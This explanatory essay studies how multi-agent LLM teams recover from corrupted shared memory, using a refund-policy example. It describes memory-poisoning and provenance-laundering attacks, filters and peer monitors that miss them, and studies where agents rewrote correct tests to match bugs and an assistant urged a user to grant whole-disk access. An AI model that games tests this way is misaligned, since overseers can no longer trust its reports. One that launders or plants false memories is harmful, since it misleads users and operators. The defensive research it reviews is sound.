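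### Which part of an agent is the code?

On one reading, agents meet the assumption well. A model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds to text, sit in a file that ordinary use does not change. The harness is conventional software. Everything else, including contexts, notes, messages and the shared store, is state. One step of the team is then

s′ = F(s, u, r)

where s is all the stored and circulating text, u is new input from outside, r is the random choice made in sampling, and F is the fixed function that the weights and harness compute. The 90-day sentence is simply part of one possible value of s. Dolev, Hendin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults*, define a transient fault as a change to an arbitrary state within a process's domain of states, and false text fits this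 definition.

Dolev, Kahil and Yagel (2014) observe in *Stateless stabilization bootstrap* that stateless programs, which keep nothing between runs, are self-stabilizing when invoked repeatedly, because each run starts from scratch. Lam and colleagues describe a language model without added memory as stateless too. For programs that do keep state, Dolev and colleagues propose first running a stateless check that the state is consistent. A harness could likewise run a fixed program over the store before each model call, although that program could test only conditions such as dates and permissions.

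F also has to stay fixed, but in some systems it does not. *EvoUndo* (2026) studies agents that modify their own harness, so part of their controlling software has become state. It concludes that developers have to design verification and recovery together with the agents' ability to modify the harness.

The other reading starts from the fact that a model's context has no boundary between instructions and data. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes this to the attention mechanism, the single calculation through which every piece of text in the context affects the others. F is therefore closer to a general interpreter, and the text in s partly determines which rule F applies.

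Stored notes can have this effect without an attacker. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested single agents with notes saved from harmless tasks. An agent using Opus 4.7 repaired ten outdated software tests and saved a note to fix the test rather than the read-only code. It was then given a correct test that failed because a permission check was broken. With the note, the agent rewrote the test to allow a user with an unknown role to delete data, although it had noticed the bug. Without the note, it left the test alone and reported the bug. On a faulty fraud check, each of Sonnet 5's six notes led it to rewrite a correct test, whereas without memory it kept the right values in all 12 sessions. Tests define part of what counts as legitimate behaviour, so in these cases the notes led the agents to change that standard to match the bug.

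Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a limit on how well a model can separate the two kinds of text internally. A model first converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, and the conversion is the same for trusted instructions and untrusted content. Suppose something inside the model has to infer from such numbers which kind of text produced them, and both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

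½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With TV at 0.9, the best possible guess is wrong 5% of the time. In the initial conversion, overlap is certain because instructions and data share words such as "the". In the later layers, which determine the model's decisions, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap, so the result there is only as strong as that assumption. They compare the problem to that of computers that hold code and data in the same memory, where attackers can supply data that the machine then runs as code. Engineers took roughly three decades, and several layers of defence, to contain those attacks.

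Pant and colleagues show that no such model can guarantee that its decisions about tools, refusals and memory writes will stay the same when someone re-encodes untrusted text without changing its meaning. The refund team needs a broader guarantee than this. The 90-day sentence causes harm through its plain meaning, so a model with this guarantee could still treat it as true.

### How the convergence proof fails

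Suppose the refund team keeps its repair rule, "Delete any entry that disagrees with the written policy," as a skill in the shared store, and a repair agent loads it every midnight. The agent is then getting its repair rule from the same store it has to repair. One more false entry, such as "The policy document is out of date; the store has the current rules", could lead the agent to keep the 90-day sentence and delete the correct ones.

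Let B be the set of stores from which this happens. If each nightly repair turns a store in B into another store in B, the team never reaches a legitimate state, so it does not converge.

This is consistent with the classical theory. The weights and harness are intact, so the definition of self-stabilization applies, and the team does not meet it. The ring with overwritable rules fails in the same way, although the mechanism that reads and follows each rule still works. To prove that the team converges, someone would have to show that the model repairs the store whatever text the store contains, including text an attacker wrote to prevent the repair.

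Random sampling does not restore the proof. Repeated clean-ups eventually succeed with probability 1 if each has at least some fixed chance of success, but corrupted text can keep lowering that chance. Suppose the repair agent has a 20% chance of success on the first night, and the chance halves every night as the team writes more entries based on the false ones. The chance that the team never recovers is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × …, or about 65%.

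Moving the repair rule into the harness recovers part of the guarantee. A program that deletes every refund approval dated more than 30 days after delivery does the same thing whatever the store contains. But if a model has to decide whether an entry agrees with the policy, it has to read the entry, which can influence its decision. The theorem from Pant and colleagues does not apply when an external program authorizes tool use and memory writes, because the model's internal calculation no longer controls them. Training can also help. The LLMON method marks text with structured tags and trains the model to carry out only instructions that the prompt explicitly invokes. This makes the separation more likely but does not guarantee it, whereas the hardware guarantees that a processor will never execute what is in RAM.

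### Candidates for a trusted base

The table lists several sources an agent team could recover from. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places at the start of a context. Another is a signed log, in which each entry carries a code computed with a secret key so that anyone can detect later changes.

| Candidate | What protects it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
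| Model weights | Ordinary use only reads the file | Further training on the team's records can carry corruption into them; they do not contain this company's policy |
| System prompt | The harness copies it from a file into each context | It shares the context with untrusted text; some agents can edit the file |
| Original task | The harness keeps the first message unedited | The message may contain the falsehood, as when a customer presents 90 days as policy |
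| Signed log | A later change breaks the signature | A signature shows who wrote an entry, and the writer may have been wrong; an agent with the key can sign anything |
| External database | Agents can read it but not write to it | Records go out of date; the team's own wrong payments come back as records |
| Human instructions | The person is outside the team | The person may rely on the team's summaries; someone may impersonate them; compaction may drop the instruction |

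Protecting a source from changes does not ensure that the agents will follow it. For example, the file containing the system prompt can be intact while the model gives more weight to a retrieved memory. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practices but says they do not create a hard security boundary. In the single-agent inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, restating the instruction to wait reduced unapproved deletions but did not end them.

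The source also has to reach the agent by a route that avoids the corrupted state. If the refund agents learn the policy only from the nightly summary, a read-only policy document does not help them. Copying verified records into the shared store may not help either, because a search may return a false entry instead. Lam and colleagues argue for separating the governance of memory from the process that keeps rewriting it. Ding and colleagues found more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it in the works they surveyed.

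No single source covers every question in a refund case. The written policy gives the 30-day limit, the carrier's database gives the delivery date, and the bank's records show whether the customer has been paid. Other facts may have no protected copy. If a support worker promised a customer an exception by phone, and the only record is a sentence in the shared store, the team has nothing to check it against.

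### Giving agents the original problem again

In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the term "re-derivability" for how much an agent can work out again from a protected source. They tested its effect with four agents working in sequence on arithmetic word problems. The first agent extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed it and the fourth formatted the answer. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's message.

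The researchers corrupted the first agent's message by adding a false intermediate step and a line with a wrong answer. They then re-grounded 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the later agents. Re-grounding means giving an agent the original, uncorrupted task or source again. In this experiment, the researchers added the problem to the agent's prompt but left the false message in place. Rebuilding the context from approved inputs would also have removed the message. All conditions used the same 120 problems and four open models, with random sampling and thinking mode turned off. The researchers matched each corrupted run with an uncorrupted run that re-grounded the same agents.

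| Model | One direct call | Pipeline, no fault | Fault, none re-grounded | Fault, three re-grounded | No fault, three re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 80.8% |
| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 38.3% |

With the fault present, re-grounding all three later agents raised accuracy on every model, by 23 to 39 percentage points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since the largest of the four adjusted p-values was about two in a million. Most of the gain came from re-grounding the agent that received the false message directly. On Qwen3-14B, re-grounding that agent alone raised accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3% and used about 60 extra tokens (pieces of text) per problem, in a pipeline that used about 918. Re-grounding the next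 agent as well raised accuracy to 60.0%, and re-grounding the last one added nothing.

The improvement came from the content of the problem, not the longer prompt. Bu and colleagues tested this by replacing some or all of the problem's words with blanks. With every word blanked, Qwen3-14B scored 19.2%, slightly below its result without re-grounding. Accuracy rose as more words were left visible, and the other models followed the same pattern. On Phi-4, the fully blanked prompts were slightly longer than the readable ones but still produced worse results.

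Part of the gain was unrelated to the fault. On Qwen3-14B, re-grounding raised accuracy by 30 points even when the message was uncorrupted, because the later agents had been working without the problem statement. It helped about 9 points more under the fault, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Phi-4 gives much stronger evidence of recovery, since re-grounding added 39 points with the fault and did not help without it. On Llama, the fault did not detectably lower accuracy even without re-grounding. In a second pipeline with three stages, re-grounding helped all four models more with the fault than without it.

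The full message history could not replace the original problem. When all later agents already had the problem, adding the earlier agents' messages, including the false one, made no detectable difference on three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points. An agent added to inspect the work also needed the problem. An inspector with it scored 36 to 61 points higher than one without it. Without the problem, the inspector changed no answers on the two Qwen models, and in healthy pipelines it lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama.

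Re-grounding did not always cancel the influence of the false message. Even with all three later agents re-grounded, replacing that message with harmless filler of the same length raised Phi-4's accuracy by another 24 points. The other models showed no clear gain, and Qwen3-14B did worse with the filler. So a refund agent that sees both the written policy and the 90-day entry might still follow the entry, depending on the model.

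The results cover a narrow range of conditions. The main experiment used arithmetic problems with checkable answers, small open models and one type of fault at one stage. No attacker had adapted the fault to the task. In further tests on six other kinds of reasoning, accuracy showed a similar collapse and recovery on tasks that required tracking a changing situation, but hardly changed on tasks with only two possible answers. Bu and colleagues disclose that they fixed their statistical plan after seeing the accuracy curves. The pipeline kept no memory between problems, so the experiment shows that agents can overcome a false message within one task, but not whether a persistent memory store would recover.

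Neither pipeline reliably beat giving the model the whole problem in a single call. Even when no fault was introduced, the four-stage version scored 12 to 32 points lower than the single call on three models, and its small lead on Phi-4 could have been chance. The three-stage version scored about the same as the single call. For tasks like these, the simplest way to avoid the damage is to keep the work in one call. The refund team has a reason to divide its work, because the agent that reads customers' emails should not be able to issue payments. The team can keep that separation and still show the policy and the customer's original message to the agents that decide the cases.

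## Noticing corruption and isolating affected agents

A protected copy of the refund policy helps only once somebody compares the team's work with it. Between Tuesday and Friday nothing prompts anyone to do that, because all seven agents respond, the payments go through, and every case note is complete and in the right format.

A system has a gray failure when at least one of its users can see that it is unhealthy but its own monitor still rates it healthy. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defined the term after studying incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Many monitors rely on a heartbeat, a regular signal that a component is running. If the part that answers requests is stuck but the part that sends heartbeats still works, the monitor still rates the system healthy. In one Azure case, virtual machines had severe network problems, but their heartbeats reached the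 monitor by a local route, so no repair began until a customer complained.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and the mistakes show up only when someone reads the output.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a single personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks kept passing during most of the incidents, and a person found about 70% of the failures by reading the output. Wu runs the system and selected only failures that the automatic checks had missed, so these figures are not general rates.

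Four of the incidents were worse than silent failures, because a language model or a fallback program turned an error into believable text. In one, error messages ended up where a nightly job's notes should have been, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### How MeshHeal reviews work and isolates agents

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, designed a method for agent teams to find gray failures without a central monitor. Their main experiments used six agents. Every task needed two abilities that no single agent had, so at least two agents had to contribute in turn. Each contribution goes through a review before the next agent can use it:

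1. A neighbouring agent with the relevant ability scores the output from 0 to 1 in three separate calls, and the median becomes the initial score.
2. A committee of two reviewers takes over if the median is 0.40 or lower, if the three scores differ widely, or if the agent is already under suspicion. The reviewers score the output independently, read each other's explanations and score it again.
3. If the average of their final scores is above 0.40, the output stands. Otherwise both reviewers write corrections, and one reviewer merges these into a replacement, which the team uses instead of the original.
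4. The score stays on the record of the agent that wrote the original, even if the team has replaced its work.

The rule about differing scores is strict because it requires a standard deviation of at least 0.55, and the maximum for three scores between 0 and 1 is about 0.58. If the median is above 0.40, the rule applies only when two scores are about 0.9 or higher and the third is close to zero.

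A healthy agent also makes mistakes, so one low score is weak evidence. MeshHeal therefore compares each agent with its normal neighbours on the same type of task and the same ability. The shortfall is the neighbours' recent average score minus the agent's own score. The agent's controller, a conventional program, averages the last eight shortfalls to get x̄ and computes

z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

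where m is the median of the neighbours' own average shortfalls and p is their 25th percentile. A high z means that the agent has fallen behind by more than healthy agents usually differ from one another.

| State | When an agent enters it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | At the start, or when z falls below 1.2 while watched | Works as usual |
| Watched | z reaches 1.2 | Works as usual, but a committee reviews every output |
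| Isolated | z is at least 2.0 in two updates in a row | Forwards tasks unchanged and receives occasional test tasks |

In an audit by Chen and colleagues, outputs from healthy agents averaged 0.89 and outputs from degraded agents 0.08, a shortfall of about 0.81. Suppose an agent with eight normal scores suddenly degrades, and its neighbours hardly differ, so that m is 0 and the divisor is 0.10. After one bad output, the average shortfall is 0.10 and z is about 1.0. z rises to about 2.0 after the second bad output and about 3.0 after the third, when the agent is isolated. The committee can correct each of those outputs, so the team has some protection before it identifies the faulty agent.

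An isolated agent does no ordinary work, so it produces no evidence that it has recovered. After ten tasks, a neighbour may send it a real task as a probe, and a committee reviews the result. The agent returns to the watched state once z falls below 2.0, and to the normal state after a later result brings z below 1.2.

Chen and colleagues measured this process in three ways. Detection delay is the number of tasks from the start of an agent's degradation until the team isolates it. Closure means that the agent then stays isolated until it recovers. This is much narrower than Dijkstra's closure, which concerns the state of the whole system rather than one agent's exclusion. Reintegration delay is the number of tasks from the agent's recovery until it returns to the normal state and stays there.

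In five runs of 630 mathematics problems, two agents degraded and recovered at different times. Detection took an average of 8 tasks for one agent and 12 for the other, ranging from 2 to 22. Closure held for both agents in every run. Reintegration took about 45 tasks on average. In the run described in detail, both agents stayed in isolation for 43 tasks after recovering.

On three sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, MeshHeal answered 83.9% correctly while two of the six agents were degraded. The best alternative, Symphony, which runs three plans in parallel and takes a vote, answered 80.7% correctly. MeshHeal used 51,000 tokens per task and Symphony used 115,000. The reduction in tokens is more consistent than the gain in accuracy. In the 630-problem runs, the two methods had almost the same accuracy after the first degradation, at 81.2% and 80.6%, and with a different pair of models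 Symphony scored 0.4 percentage points higher.

Reviewers fixed only 15 of the 32 wrong final answers that reached the correction step. They left 14 unchanged, replaced 3 with other wrong answers, and made one of 32 correct answers wrong. MeshHeal's detector, which compares agents with their peers, did better than a fixed score threshold. With one pair of models, it caught both degraded agents without isolating any of the four healthy ones, while the threshold isolated all four.

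### Poisoned memory is harder to see

Chen and colleagues simulated degradation by switching an agent from a strong model to a much weaker one, which made the agent worse at almost everything. In the main experiments, the strong model had about 120 billion parameters and the weak one had about 1 billion. The agent recovered when the researchers switched the strong model back on, so MeshHeal detected the recovery but did not cause it.

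A refund agent that has read the 90-day entry still has its strong model and decides most claims correctly. Suppose one claim in 20 arrives between day 31 and day 90, and the agent gets only those wrong. With the scores from the audit, its average shortfall is about 0.04 and z is about 0.4, a third of the level at which MeshHeal starts watching an agent. The detector would reach its isolation threshold only when two of the last eight claims were late, which happens about 6% of the time. The retailer could make the errors stand out by treating late claims as a separate type of task, provided that the reviewers recognised them as errors.

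The reviewers may not notice the corruption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the neighbours' scores remaining representative of healthy work. If all four deciding agents have retrieved the same false sentence, they will approve one another's decisions, and none will show a shortfall. MeshHeal also instructs the reviewer of a final answer to take the earlier agent's part as given. A refund reviewer with the same instructions would check that a decision follows from the case file, even if the file cites a false 90-day rule. Including the written policy in the reviewer's context should help, since the inspectors that Bu and colleagues tested did far better when they could see the original problem.

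*Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) combines anomaly detection modelled on the immune system with trust scores and gossip, in which agents pass information to one another. The researchers report that their system was more resilient than other agent teams. Gossip can spread a warning quickly, but it could presumably spread a false accusation just as quickly if the agents judging others were corrupted.

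Isolating an agent also leaves the shared store unchanged. If the retailer isolates the agent that saved the 90-day entry, the other agents will keep retrieving it. A team with a shared store may need to isolate the entry and anything derived from it instead.

### Content, provenance and disagreement

A detector can check an entry's wording, its source, or whether it conflicts with something else. Checking the wording is the easiest to automate but probably the least useful against the 90-day rule.

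In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the content filter in his own company's memory product, using one agent's memory at a time. He added 360 false memories, about 1.2% of the total, for 120 questions about long chat histories. The memories were ordinary sentences, such as a statement that a user had 15 playlists when the true number was 20. The filter blocked none of them, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The same filter caught up to 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but a filter that checks only the sentence about playlists cannot detect that the number is wrong.

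Adjusting the detection threshold does not remove this limit. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, had a language model score memories for malice and varied the threshold at which the system blocked an action. The only threshold that stopped all 81 attacks also stopped all 27 legitimate actions. The strictest tested threshold that allowed every legitimate action let about 26% of the attacks succeed.

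Confident wording can help an attacker. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents a single-agent memory that estimates each statement's reliability from its phrasing. It gave false statements written in an authoritative style an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

Singh's remedy caps a report's reliability according to its source, so the report's wording can lower its reliability but not raise it above the cap. The memory stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. If there are two possible values, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it names by r/(1 − r). A web page capped at 0.2 therefore cuts those odds to a quarter, and repeating a false claim raises the probability of the true value. In simulations, 50 false reports from such a source never overturned a belief based on four trusted reports. The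 same rule also works against honest corrections, and accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when true updates came from a source capped at 0.3.

Karunanidhi found a similar trade-off with a simpler method, which adds a bonus to the search scores of memories from trusted sources. At the product's original setting, the bonus could offset a difference of at most 0.175 in similarity to the question. The false memories repeated the question's wording, which raised their similarity by 0.32, so the bonus made no detectable difference. A stronger bonus raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 47.5%. But when he planted no false memories and marked the ones that held the true answers as untrusted, the stronger bonus cut accuracy from 86% to 4%, because the search no longer returned the memories with the answers. He suggests reserving a limited share of the search results for untrusted material, but has not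 built this.

Of these signals, only disagreement can bear directly on whether the 90-day rule is true, and its usefulness depends on what the team compares. Agreement among agents that read the same store adds no evidence that the rule is true, even if they use a consensus protocol. A conflict between the rule and the written policy is strong evidence that the rule is wrong. Even then, a reviewer may see that something is wrong without knowing what. In *MAESTRO*, model judges often agreed on whether a run had failed but disagreed about the type of failure.

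### How false text acquires a trusted origin

Provenance helps only if the recorded origin is the real one. Louck uses "laundering" to mean making untrusted text look as if it came from a trusted source, and describes three ways it can happen. An agent can summarise a web page, and the memory system then files the summary as the agent's own note. A trusted tool can return text that an attacker supplied. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places so it seems to have independent support.

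All three could happen to the 90-day sentence through the team's routine case notes and summaries, without further effort from an attacker. By Friday, the entry's recorded author is a trusted team member.

The source limits in Singh's simulation failed against laundering, in which the same false reports passed through a trusted tool and took on its high reliability. The laundered reports overturned the true belief every time, but never did so when the memory gave them the low reliability of their original source. Singh simulated this correct labelling but did not build a system that tracks origins through real tools, and considers such tracking the hard part of the defence.

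Louck did build such a system and tested it with eight models, again with a single agent. The figures below show the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action and the share of legitimate but unconfirmed requests it carried out without asking.

| Basis for trusting a memory | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Unconfirmed legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
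| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Its content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| A record of what it was derived from | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Its original source, fixed at the time of writing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The derivation records failed because laundering broke the link to the untrusted source or replaced it with a link to a trusted one. Louck also tried refusing every action whose derivation was unclear. This stopped laundering by summary, but 74% of the attacks through trusted tools still worked. It also blocked every legitimate action whose derivation was unclear.

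In Louck's own design, a program outside the model labels each memory by the channel it arrived on, and anything made from untrusted material inherits that label. An action that depends on an untrusted value needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources, or the user's approval of that exact action. The 90-day rule would keep the label "customer" through every summary. Because no trusted source supports the rule, the payment agent would have to ask a manager.

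Louck checked the design exhaustively on a small formal model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. The result depends on the labels being correct when they are first attached. The design also doesn't cover memory shared between agents, so a refund team would have to pass the labels along with every message and shared entry. Most refund cases start with a customer's email, so most case notes would be untrusted. The payment agent would then often need confirmation from the policy document, the carrier's database or a manager.

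### The cost of false alarms and of late detection

When few entries are false, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. MeshHeal's committees gave a low score to 88% of the outputs from degraded agents and 4.4% of those from healthy ones. Suppose a check on the refund store were equally accurate, and two of the 200 entries written each day were false. On average, the check would flag about nine true entries and 1.8 false ones a day, so about one alarm in six would be right.

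Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Reviewing an agent more closely uses some extra tokens, while rejecting a memory entry discards its contents. Karunanidhi found that two widely used detectors flagged 43% of harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks. If such a detector decided which entries to reject, the memory would lose many ordinary notes about passwords or security settings.

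Isolating agents also reduces the team's capacity. Huang and colleagues describe an incident in which Azure repeatedly restarted an overloaded storage server and then removed it, which put more load on the other servers until they failed in turn. MeshHeal's experiments were designed to avoid this problem, with at least one healthy agent still able to perform each ability. If the refund team isolated two of its four deciding agents, the other two would each have twice as many cases, and they may well have read the same false entry.

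A failure costs more the longer it goes undetected. If the team pays two wrong refunds a day, a failure that lasts 13 hours costs about one refund, and one that lasts 60 days costs 120. Someone also has to clean up more entries derived from the false one. In Wu's experience, finding a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

Adding checks shortens the delay mainly for kinds of failure that have happened before. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that checks added afterwards would substantially block 13 from happening again. Because of a naming error, 67 checks had run empty code for months and always passed. This was discovered only when a deliberately introduced fault failed to trigger one of them. Wu's system also uses a language model to criticise the previous day's output. The model found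 real problems, including an invented claim, but it also made mistakes, such as once reporting that a complete text was cut off.

A person who reads a few complete cases each week and compares them with the policy would probably catch the 90-day rule sooner than any of these automatic checks, if the sample included late claims.

### What to freeze first

Once somebody suspects that the 90-day entry is corrupted, the team can freeze the agents' outside actions, their writes to the store, or their messages to each other. None of these studies compares different orders for these freezes, so the team has to choose based on what each one prevents.

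The freeze should start with outside actions, because a wrong refund may be impossible to get back, whereas a wrong note can be corrected later. Louck's design similarly blocks actions that rest on untrusted memory but still allows that memory to appear in answers. The freeze can be narrow enough to hold only refunds requested more than 30 days after delivery, which delays perhaps two customers a day.

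The next step is to restrict writes to memory, because any new case note may repeat the false rule. Rejecting all new notes would lose the record of the day's work, so the harness can save them in a separate area that the agents' searches do not cover. It also has to block retrieval of the suspect entry, because agents can still read existing entries while writes are frozen.

To find which agents the entry affected, the retailer needs a log of what each agent's context contained. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes information that influenced an action from evidence that supports it. The 90-day sentence influenced every approval that relied on it but was not valid evidence for any of them. Checking only whether the agents' conclusions are well supported would miss some of the agents that read the sentence. The survey also found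 that few systems report protecting such logs against tampering.

Cutting off an agent's messages can usually wait, because agents need them to hand over cases, and a false message mostly wastes time while the risky payments are on hold. MeshHeal offers a useful compromise, in which an isolated agent's controller still forwards tasks but its model writes nothing. If an attacker may control the agent, however, the harness should cut off its messages and tool access at once, because it can keep producing new falsehoods for as long as other agents read them.

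The warning should go to a manager by a route outside the team. In one of Wu's incidents, the system saved an alert in the assistant's chat history. Thirty-six minutes later, when the user asked about something else, the assistant said it was following up on the alert and told the user to give a background program access to the whole disk. A note in the refund store that the 90-day rule might be wrong could cause a similar problem if the nightly summary kept the rule but dropped the doubt.

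## Judging whether a corrupted store will correct itself

With late refunds on hold, the manager could let the agents write notes again without removing the false ones already in the store, hoping correct notes will gradually outnumber them. Most claims still arrive within 30 days, and some agents will read the written policy and record the right rule. Whether the share of false notes falls depends largely on how often an agent repeats a false note it retrieves.

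Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured this with a single agent and an append-only store, where records are added but never changed or removed. Each main run concerned one number for an invented company, such as its revenue, so the model could not know the answer from training. The store started with ten records, and usually nine of them gave a false figure that differed from the true one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, a program picked eight records at random, the agent used them to answer a plain question, and the program added the answer to the store. The prompt did not warn the agent about errors. The researchers planted no records after the start, so every later false record came from the agent.

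### When false records multiply

Let n be the number of records in the store, f the share of them that are false, and k the number the agent retrieves at each step, which is eight here. The copy function γ(φ) is the probability that the agent gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the retrieved records are false. The researchers calculated it from counts in the runs, and the table gives it for three of their five models, averaged over 44 invented companies. A run counts as captured if more than half of its records are false at the end.

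| Model | 4 of 8 false | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Runs captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 4% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 30 of 44 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 40% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 31 of 44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 68% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 44 of 44 |

Gemma gave the true figure at least 90% of the time when two or more of the eight records contained it. When only one did, Gemma repeated the falsehood 93% of the time.

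The false share then changes according to

df/dt = (γ_eff(f) − f) / n

where t counts steps and γ_eff(f) is the probability that the next record is false. To get γ_eff(f), one averages γ over the numbers of false records that could turn up among the k when the false share is f. Suppose 30 of 100 records are false and the next one has a 20% chance of being false. The expected result is 30.2 false records out of 101, so f falls from 0.300 to 0.299. The share falls whenever the agent writes falsehoods at a lower rate than the store already contains them. Dividing by n reflects the fact that one record matters less in a large store.

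When only a few records in the store are false, this gives a simple threshold. The chance that one of them is among the k retrieved is about k × f, and the agent then copies it with probability γ(1/k). New falsehoods therefore appear at a rate of about k × f × γ(1/k), which exceeds f if γ(1/k) exceeds 1/k. With eight records retrieved, the share of false records grows if the agent repeats a lone falsehood more than 12.5% of the time. Retrieving more records lowers the threshold, because a false one is more likely to be among them.

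Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities. Each falsehood named another real capital, and one record in ten was false at the start. The copy rate correctly indicated whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs, and in 39 of 40 comparison runs with invented companies. However, they measured the copy rate during those same runs, so it was not a forecast made in advance. The false share also fell in most of the runs. Only about 19 of the 360 ended captured, so always predicting a fall could have been right up to 95% of the time. All 360 runs used one of two small models.

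The equation is less accurate when most of the store is already false. At a false share of 90%, it predicts that the share will fall for four of the five models, but those four ended captured in 68 to 82% of their runs. This may be partly because the equation treats the retrieved records as independent draws. If a store holds nine false records and one true one, any eight retrieved include at least seven false ones. With the copy rates in the table, Gemma's first answer would then be false about 94% of the time, whereas the equation gives 80%.

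### Two outcomes and a misleading average

Of the first 15 runs that started with 90% false records, eight ended with at most 31% false and seven with at least 51%. In a repeat with 220 runs on new companies, 39 ended in the lower range, 173 in the higher range and 8 in between. If the results had been spread evenly, about 45 would have fallen in between.

This happens because copying is self-reinforcing. A few true answers early on make the next retrieval more likely to include true records, which leads to more true answers, and false answers have the opposite effect. The researchers checked this by replacing the model with a simulated reader that wrote a falsehood 30% of the time, regardless of what it retrieved. More than a third of those runs ended in the middle range.

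Two of Gemma's runs diverged at the first step. They differed only in the company and the figures. Both started with 90% of their records false, and in both the first retrieval contained seven false records and one true one. In one run Gemma answered correctly, went on to write the truth 148 times out of 150, and finished with 7% of the store false. In the other it repeated the falsehood at the first step, never wrote the truth, and finished with 99% of the store false. In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps correctly indicated the outcome. The researchers cannot explain why the outcome is settled so early.

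An average over such runs describes few of them. The final false share averaged 79% across the 220 runs, but only 18 finished within ten percentage points of that. In 20 further runs with Gemma, one record in ten was false at the start. Half of these runs ended captured, and the final false share averaged 46%, although no run finished between 31% and 51%. Such a store does not converge on one result, since the same starting share can lead to either outcome.

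Larger models did not do better. When nine in ten records were false at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended captured in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. The combined rate was 0.850, while the researchers had predicted less than 0.5. Both models are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

Knowing the answer from training seems to help. When all eight retrieved records named the wrong capital, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the countries and regions they knew least about and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Even when nine in ten records were false at the start, only about 17% of runs on real capitals ended captured, while 70 to 82% of the same two models' runs on invented companies did. A refund agent is closer to the invented-company case, because no model learns this retailer's refund period in training.

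### The most that a store can get wrong

In an append-only store, the true records that were there at the start stay there. This sets a maximum for the false share:

f_max = (F₀ + W) / (n₀ + W + R)

Here n₀ is the number of records at the start, F₀ the number of those that are false, W the number of records the agent writes, and R the number of verified true records that someone adds. The maximum applies when every record the agent writes is false.

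Suppose the refund store holds ten notes about the refund period, nine of which wrongly say 90 days, and the agents add 150 more that repeat the error. Now 159 of the 160 notes, or 99.4%, are false. If agents retrieve eight notes at random, the one true note turns up in only 5% of searches. Adding 40 notes copied from the written policy lowers the false share to 159/200, or 79.5%. At least one true note then turns up in about 85% of searches, but on average fewer than two of the eight notes are true. Gemma mostly repeated the falsehood when it had one true record and seven false ones, so 40 good notes might not be enough.

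A store that improves without help also keeps its old errors. Gemma's successful run ended with 11 false records out of 160, so a random retrieval of eight would still include at least one about 44% of the time. The refund team's agents would likewise keep seeing the 90-day rule long after they had stopped writing it.

Models can often still retrieve the right answer from a corrupted store, even when most of their answers are wrong. The researchers built stores with 90% false records and had four models answer questions from them. With a single retrieval, the models were right 13 to 23% of the time. With eight separate retrievals, at least one answer was right for 63 to 75% of the questions. If a refund agent sometimes answers 30 days and sometimes 90, the store probably still holds both rules, but you can't tell from the disagreement which one is correct.

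### Verified records help most when they come early

Chen and colleagues also tested whether it matters when verified records are added. They added the same number at the start of a run, at even intervals or at the end. The table shows the share of runs that ended captured. Without any verified records, the share was 47%. Each figure is based on 15 runs.

| Verified records added | At the start | Evenly | At the end |
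|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

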